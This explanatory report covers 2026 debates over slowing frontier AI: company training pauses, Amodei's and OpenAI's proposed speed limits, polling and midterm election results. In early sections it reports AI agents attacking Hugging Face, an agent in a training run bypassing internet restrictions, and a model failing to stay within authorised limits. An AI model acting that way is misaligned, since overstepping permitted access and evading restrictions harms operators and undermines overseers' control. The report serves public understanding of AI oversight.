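- New guidelines could define safe forms of collaboration. The Biden administration withdrew the old ones in December 2024, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. One research group proposed a market-share threshold of 25% for research collaborations, which a group including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly exceed.

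Most of these options would help companies share safety research and test results but would not clearly allow them to agree on a slower pace. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Embedded evaluators also pose little legal risk, since each company can invite them without consulting its rivals. Unless Congress acts, the legally safest course is for each company to set its own pace.

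## The companies' delays and proposed speed limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs and releases in 2026. Most of the delays have lasted weeks, and each company decides for itself when to end them. On 30 November the heads of both companies also proposed limits that would apply to their rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to write the limits into law, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want the companies to agree on them.

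### What the companies have held back

OpenAI's first delay came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

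The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

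Anthropic also paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. Its main delay is to the pretraining of its next model, which it had planned to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. UA.News reports that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei says no incident caused the delay.

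According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

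| When | What the company held back | What continued | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Preparations for Astra's launch on 3 September | Over |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Other training; the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | The training pause appears to be over |
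| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Presumably existing products and work on weaker models | Unclear; OpenAI described it in the past tense on 30 November |
| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Apparently still unreleased |
| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one | Sales of existing models | In force |
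| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and safety work | In force until January, possibly longer |

Meta also delayed a version of its model Muse, which Mark Zuckerberg attributed in September to safety and security concerns.

*‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He acknowledges that the smaller-scale research will make up some, but not all, of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 10% on the day of the announcement, but they were also recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

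### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It removed this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

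The November delay looks a lot like what the old pledge would have required. Anthropic judged its safeguards inadequate for the next model, so it waited. It counts in the company's favour that it did so in a race Amodei describes as close, because the new policy would have let it carry on in that situation.

Unlike the current delay, the old pledge gave employees and outsiders a condition to hold Anthropic to. The company does not seem to have restored the pledge, and the executives who chose the delay can end it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then stop.

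### Why they single out AI that builds AI

Amodei considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous for any company to attempt. When each model helps build the next, new models arrive sooner. People then have less time to study each one and understand less about how it was made, and an unnoticed fault in one model could affect the design of the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might lose control of AI systems as a result. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon.

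Anthropic's engineers once wrote all their own code, and later copied short pieces from chatbots. By May 2026, the company says, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make these estimates, which is a good reason to treat them with caution.

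OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. More than half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). OpenAI wants to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

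None of these figures measures how much faster the models are improving. In a public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a less certain estimate, with a central value just under two and a factor above two considered plausible.

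METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic checking, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own recent estimates had been about 1.5 and 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the findings, quotes METR as saying that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and that AI assistance probably caused most of it.

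Nobody has shown that progress has doubled, although METR's staff would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may have sped up more than the rest of research.

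Employees who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be bad at judging their own productivity. But both figures could be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the process. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. The whole process would then be only about 1.85 times as fast, and further improvement would depend mostly on the slow half.

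In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. The finding could justify new laws, but the public has to take METR's word for it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessment relied on. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He gave the sensible reason that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster.

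METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for companies whose models are at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

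1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to publish serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, mainly for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and dangers to national security. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
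3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered by the law would have to give them access like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be largely exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Government could limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy a model that has reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would leave the levels to the agency.

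Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and is trying out a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into making later models more capable. If the company judges the model safe to use internally, staff can still use it for safety and security research during that time. Amodei may lengthen the wait.

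Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would be strict enough in practice. He points out that the leading companies already test their models, and that a reluctant company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He says Anthropic keeps one safety framework to comply with a California law and another for its own use. He also thinks evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. If so, the third principle needs a legal definition of "access like an employee's" before the other principles can rely on it.

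### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build its first model. It needs each model's help to build the next, which takes a third less time. The last column adds a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, before the company puts each new model to work.

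| Model | Days to build | Finished without waits | Finished with 75-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | 80 | Day 200 | Day 275 |
| 3 | 53 | Day 253 | Day 403 |
| 4 | 36 | Day 289 | Day 514 |
| 5 | 24 | Day 313 | Day 613 |

The four waits roughly double the total time and keep at least 75 days between one model and the next, however good the models become at research. Without the waits, the models arrive faster and faster, and if the company could keep this up forever, it would finish every later model before day 360. That outcome is absurd, but it is roughly what people mean by self-improvement "accelerating out of control", as Amodei puts it. Anthropic's 14-day version of the wait would add only 56 days to the total and let the models arrive much closer together.

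The example assumes that research stops during each wait, but staff would carry on with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) accounted for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both are far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain when he called for pacing in September. The estimates depend on the forecasting model, which nobody can test yet, but their objection that research would continue during a wait is sound.

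Companies also work on several models at once. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express. If a new model is ready every month or so, a 75-day wait delays each one by 75 days, but the models can still come into use a month apart, so the wait acts more like a one-off delay than a lasting slowdown.

The steady one-third saving is the least realistic part of the example. Training runs need chips and time however good the researchers are, so the saving would probably shrink. A company could also avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable".

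A wait could be worthwhile even if it barely delayed superintelligence, because people would have two or three months to examine each model before it influenced the next one. This may be the best argument for Amodei's proposal, and it does not depend on any forecast. Anthropic's 14 days look very short for such an examination. Outside testers could run standard evaluations in that time but would have little left to investigate anything odd.

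### Altman and Brockman's rising limit

Amodei mainly wants time to make AI safe, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman therefore want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and say OpenAI would rather never build one than give up human control of the future.

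Days earlier, Axios had embarrassed Anthropic by reporting that some of its employees expected people to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the reporting, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Under OpenAI's plan, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving up to each new tier of capability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The standards would allow different technical approaches but apply equally to every company.

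The test at the first threshold would mainly check whether people can still monitor a model, meaning see and understand what it is doing. This is a sensible place to start because most other safeguards depend on noticing misbehaviour. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Some of its own models might not pass, given the incidents of the summer.

OpenAI would use *perplexity*, along with other evaluations, to decide which tier a model belongs to. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest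 approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its progress, although competitors could learn from the figures.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Companies test on different texts and divide words into different pieces. He also concedes that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This is a serious weakness, because much recent progress has come from such techniques. A company could keep its perplexity constant and still build a far more capable agent. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

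Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, a paper from 2022, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small models. By that measure AI passed human ability years ago, so perplexity can show how fast models are improving but not how far ahead of people they are. The comparison with people would have to rely mostly on the "other evaluations".

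Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if companies would have to stop at a threshold until they could monitor their models. But OpenAI has not proposed a number for any threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

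### Who would enforce each plan

Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. In his plan, an agency would set the thresholds, licensed testers would check the models, and the government could block training or release. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that obeyed them would remain liable for damage caused by carelessness. His company, Anthropic, has been less clear about state laws. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

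OpenAI's plan depends on an agreement between the companies. It gives governments no defined role and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In its account of its September pause, OpenAI complained that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. An agreement that nobody verifies would leave OpenAI in the same position. Agreeing to limit their products' abilities would also expose rivals to the competition law risks that other forms of coordinated slowdown carry.

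The two plans could work together. Amodei welcomed the publication of perplexity figures as a step towards a shared measure of capability. Like OpenAI's tiers, his fifth principle would require better safeguards before a company went beyond a certain level. An agency could adopt and enforce the tiers if the companies first agreed on how to measure capability.

### Objections to the limits

Neither plan defines its thresholds, so it is hard to tell how strict either would be. Amodei has a reasonable excuse, because Congress would struggle to keep the numbers current, as PauseAI's outdated limits suggest. But leaving them to an agency makes the choice of officials very important, because officials could set the bar for a "much more capable" model so high that the waiting period never applies.

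Other critics fear that the agency would be too strict. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agency that could keep extending the waiting period could hold back a company it disliked. Amodei wants it to follow clear procedures, which would help if they required the agency to publish its reasons and allowed companies to appeal to a court. The same concern applies to private control, since a few executives now make these decisions without any such procedures.

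Rivals have continued developing AI. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google executive said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. One company's delay may therefore affect which company leads more than how fast the most advanced models improve. A delay can still make that company's models safer, and Amodei hopes others will copy it. He would also restrict China's access to chips so that American rules don't give China the lead.

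Campaigners, by contrast, object that neither plan includes Lifland's call to stop now or the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race wants. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone, including China, took part. Amodei's best-known reason for rejecting a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, would not apply in that case. If he still opposed it, he would have to rely on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely, which his critics doubt.

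## What polls and the 2026 elections show

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and people in both parties told pollsters so throughout 2026. The elections of 3 November were a better test of how much people care, because answering a poll takes almost no effort. Voters in dozens of towns restricted data centres, and several candidates who had attacked the AI industry won important races. But nobody could vote on whether companies should slow the development of frontier models, so campaigners have to infer support for that from votes on other issues.

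### Two surveys from September 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

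About 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over.

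A week earlier, from 16 to 18 September, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

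CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it too, but that views did not closely follow party or age. The weak link to party is hard to reconcile with the 22-point gap between the parties in the AP-NORC survey. An earlier YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, conducted from 29 May to 1 June, found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Some Republicans may have changed their answer after Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but YouGov and AP-NORC also use different panels, which could explain part of the difference.

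The evidence on age is just as mixed, and gives little support to a campaign that treats AI as either a young person's issue or an old person's. In YouGov's June poll, 28% of adults under 45 found the pace about right, compared with 18% of older people. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI. In Quinnipiac University's March poll (2026), 39% of millennials and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned about AI.

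### How the wording changes the answer

People's answers depend partly on which benefits of slower progress the question mentions. Pew Research Center asked only about the pace of AI in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A Gallup question, quoted by Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, mentioned safety and data security. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of China. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite the institute's polling on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

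| What people had to judge | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Whether AI is moving faster than they expected | 51% faster | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 |
| Keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour | Gallup, September 2025, in Gold |
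| Careful development, or a rapid advance to stay ahead of China | About 8 in 10 for careful development | Fox News, December 2025 |
| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters in favour | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| No superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% in favour | Future of Life Institute, in Roussel and colleagues |
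| Stopping AI completely | Very few in favour | CBS News, September 2026 |

These polls also differ in date and sample, so the wording does not explain every difference. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16% did. AP-NORC found almost the same share as Pew for "too quickly", but more people who thought the pace was right or too slow. The belief that AI is moving too fast therefore seems firm, while some of those who chose the other answers may not have had an opinion.

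Gallup's 80% is the easiest figure to misuse, because someone who cares only about the privacy of her medical records can agree with Gallup's question without wanting anyone to delay a frontier model. Quinnipiac's question looks similar to Pew's but measures surprise, and a person can be both surprised by fast progress and pleased about it.

A large majority can support a pause while only a tiny minority supports stopping AI, because a pause "until" something happens sounds temporary. The word may reassure people more than it should. PauseAI's pause, for example, might never end, and people don't learn that from a short survey question.

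The answers to questions about China are also hard to reconcile. Most voters in the Fox News poll preferred care to speed when they had to choose. Respondents to the CBS News survey could choose both, and most wanted to slow down and also to develop AI faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too, or if America had a large enough lead to slow down and stay ahead.

### Opinion since the 2023 letter

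About 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause in 2023 polls, according to Roussel and colleagues. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used what it considered more neutral wording that spring and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a more general question since 2021, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the open letter was also published. The movement has grown since then, but the figure has not visibly changed.

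Pew last surveyed the public in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the share who think AI is moving too fast was about the same in Pew's February survey as in AP-NORC's September one, and YouGov had put it at 71% in May. If the attack alarmed the public, it mostly alarmed people who already held that view. Fears about jobs have grown more clearly, with 71% in June expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

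### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. The polling company Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while only 39% of Americans did. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

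British opinion is closer to American opinion. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, the group that lobbies Parliament. It found that 60% wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than people, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Both results help campaigners in London, but a treaty would also need support in Beijing, and the Ipsos figures give Chinese officials little reason to think their public wants one.

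### Polls that campaigners commission

The ControlAI and Future of Life Institute polls come from advocacy groups, but their results are not obviously wrong. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the Future of Life Institute's figure on superintelligence, although two of the paper's seven contributors work for the institute.

Some campaigners use cheaper methods than AP-NORC. *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, which questioned 1,007 likely voters through web panels on 10 and 11 June. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so nearly every household has some chance of an invitation. People usually join web panels by signing up, and pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education and past votes. Weighting works well for many questions, but the results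 can still be skewed if people who like filling in online surveys also feel differently about technology. YouGov also recruits volunteers, so the method is not unique to campaigners.

The choice of questions matters more. A group that wants a pause will ask whether people want one until AI is safe, but it has no reason to ask whether they would still want it if it delayed a cancer drug or let a Chinese company take the lead. An industry group would ask about those drawbacks and leave out the question about safety.

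### How much AI matters to voters

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters in the autumn how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, just behind abortion and gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%. The share was 54% among those planning to vote for Democrats and 34% among those planning to vote for Republicans. Most people who think AI is moving too fast evidently choose candidates for other reasons.

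They care more about data centres near their homes. In the same survey, 61% disliked political leaders who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them for it. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them.

The exit polls found a stronger effect. In NBC's, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56%, but for "AI and data centers" together, a difference that matters if the figure is used as evidence about frontier AI. Voters could also name several major factors, and after a campaign full of advertisements about data centres, many would probably say they mattered if asked directly.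 In Marquette's Wisconsin poll, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among voters' concerns.

Even fewer people do anything about AI besides vote. If AP-NORC's polling is right, roughly 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast, but the largest marches to stop the AI race have drawn a few hundred people.

### What the political committees spent and won

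Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Public First, founded by former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) traces their donors through federal records, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) counts their spending and victories.

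| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

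The victory counts make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) makes the same criticism of AI and cryptocurrency committees as a group, saying they won races that were already safe. An early count in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side these committees supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

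Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the losses are weak evidence about AI. The two AI networks had largely avoided competitive races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis published by The Intercept on 29 October, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept linked this retreat to public hostility to data centres.

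The primary for a House seat in Manhattan was the clearest fight over AI regulation. Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, lost in June even though the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, the network attacking him. One primary has many causes, but the result suggests that supporting regulation isn't enough to win an election. The victory also cost Leading the Future some funding. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

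Its largest bet failed in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) adds that an affiliate of Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, while the network did better with Democrats. Two of those Democrats, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had written state AI laws and will now serve in Congress. Party may therefore explain many of the results better than AI policy does.

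A candidate who wins with a committee's help may also ignore its positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the committee's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Neither network campaigned for slowing AI, and both promote the technology.

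### The votes on data centres

The only direct votes were on local construction. The Free Press Journal, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, counts 41 measures to restrict data centres on ballots in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio, and voters sided against the industry on 40. The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) gives at least 45 measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports at least 50 for the whole year, with 46 of the 47 decided so far going against the industry. The measures ranged from outright bans to non-binding advisory votes, so the tally does not show what each town decided.

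The exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the measure would not have affected the large data centre already under construction there. The mayor denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. A councilman feared that the developer would take its site out of the town, which would then lose tax revenue. Unlike most towns voting on a future project, Harwood already had the building, and its voters wanted the money.

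People can oppose a data centre without caring how fast AI develops. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. In their answers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives some evidence that attitudes to AI also matter, since voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help were more open to one. People who give practical reasons may also dislike AI itself.

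### Did voters choose to slow AI down?

Ohio's Senate race is probably the best example of a major race in which data centres mattered. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, unseated Jon Husted, the Republican senator, after attacking him for supporting tax breaks for data-centre developers. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and a party has little reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weaknesses.

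Governor Greg Abbott of Texas promised to make the state the centre of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Gina Hinojosa beat him after arguing that his pause was "in name only". Both candidates ended up offering restrictions, so the result doesn't show how many Texans wanted them, but Abbott's change of position shows that he thought voters were moving towards them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) names House races in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania where Democrats won with the same approach.

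Democrats also won in places where AI was not the main subject. A survey reported in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for a Democrat, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, but the researchers are cautious about the cause. A single survey cannot establish whether data centres changed anyone's vote or whether people who had already turned against Trump then turned against the industry he supports. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republicans, which suggests that any effect was limited. Five weeks before the election, 23% of adults in the AP-NORC survey trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

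Voters clearly supported restrictions on local data centres, and the elections of Wiener and Rutinel show that candidates with a record of regulating AI can win seats in Congress. The evidence that voters support slowing frontier development is weaker. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, but someone who believes that might want a pause, better rules for schools, or just cheaper electricity.

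The vote could still slow AI a little. Texas has roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and Hinojosa wants an immediate moratorium. Developers may move their projects to other states, however. In Washington, Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and wants the new House majority to act. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

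## The White House refusal and competition with China

Even if the new Congress passed a law to slow AI development, Donald Trump could veto it. He has rejected a slowdown ever since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one in September 2026. When he met Xi Jinping at the White House that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Many people fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone, including many who are far more worried about AI than Trump is.

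### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who came to the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of oversight:

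1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other layers.

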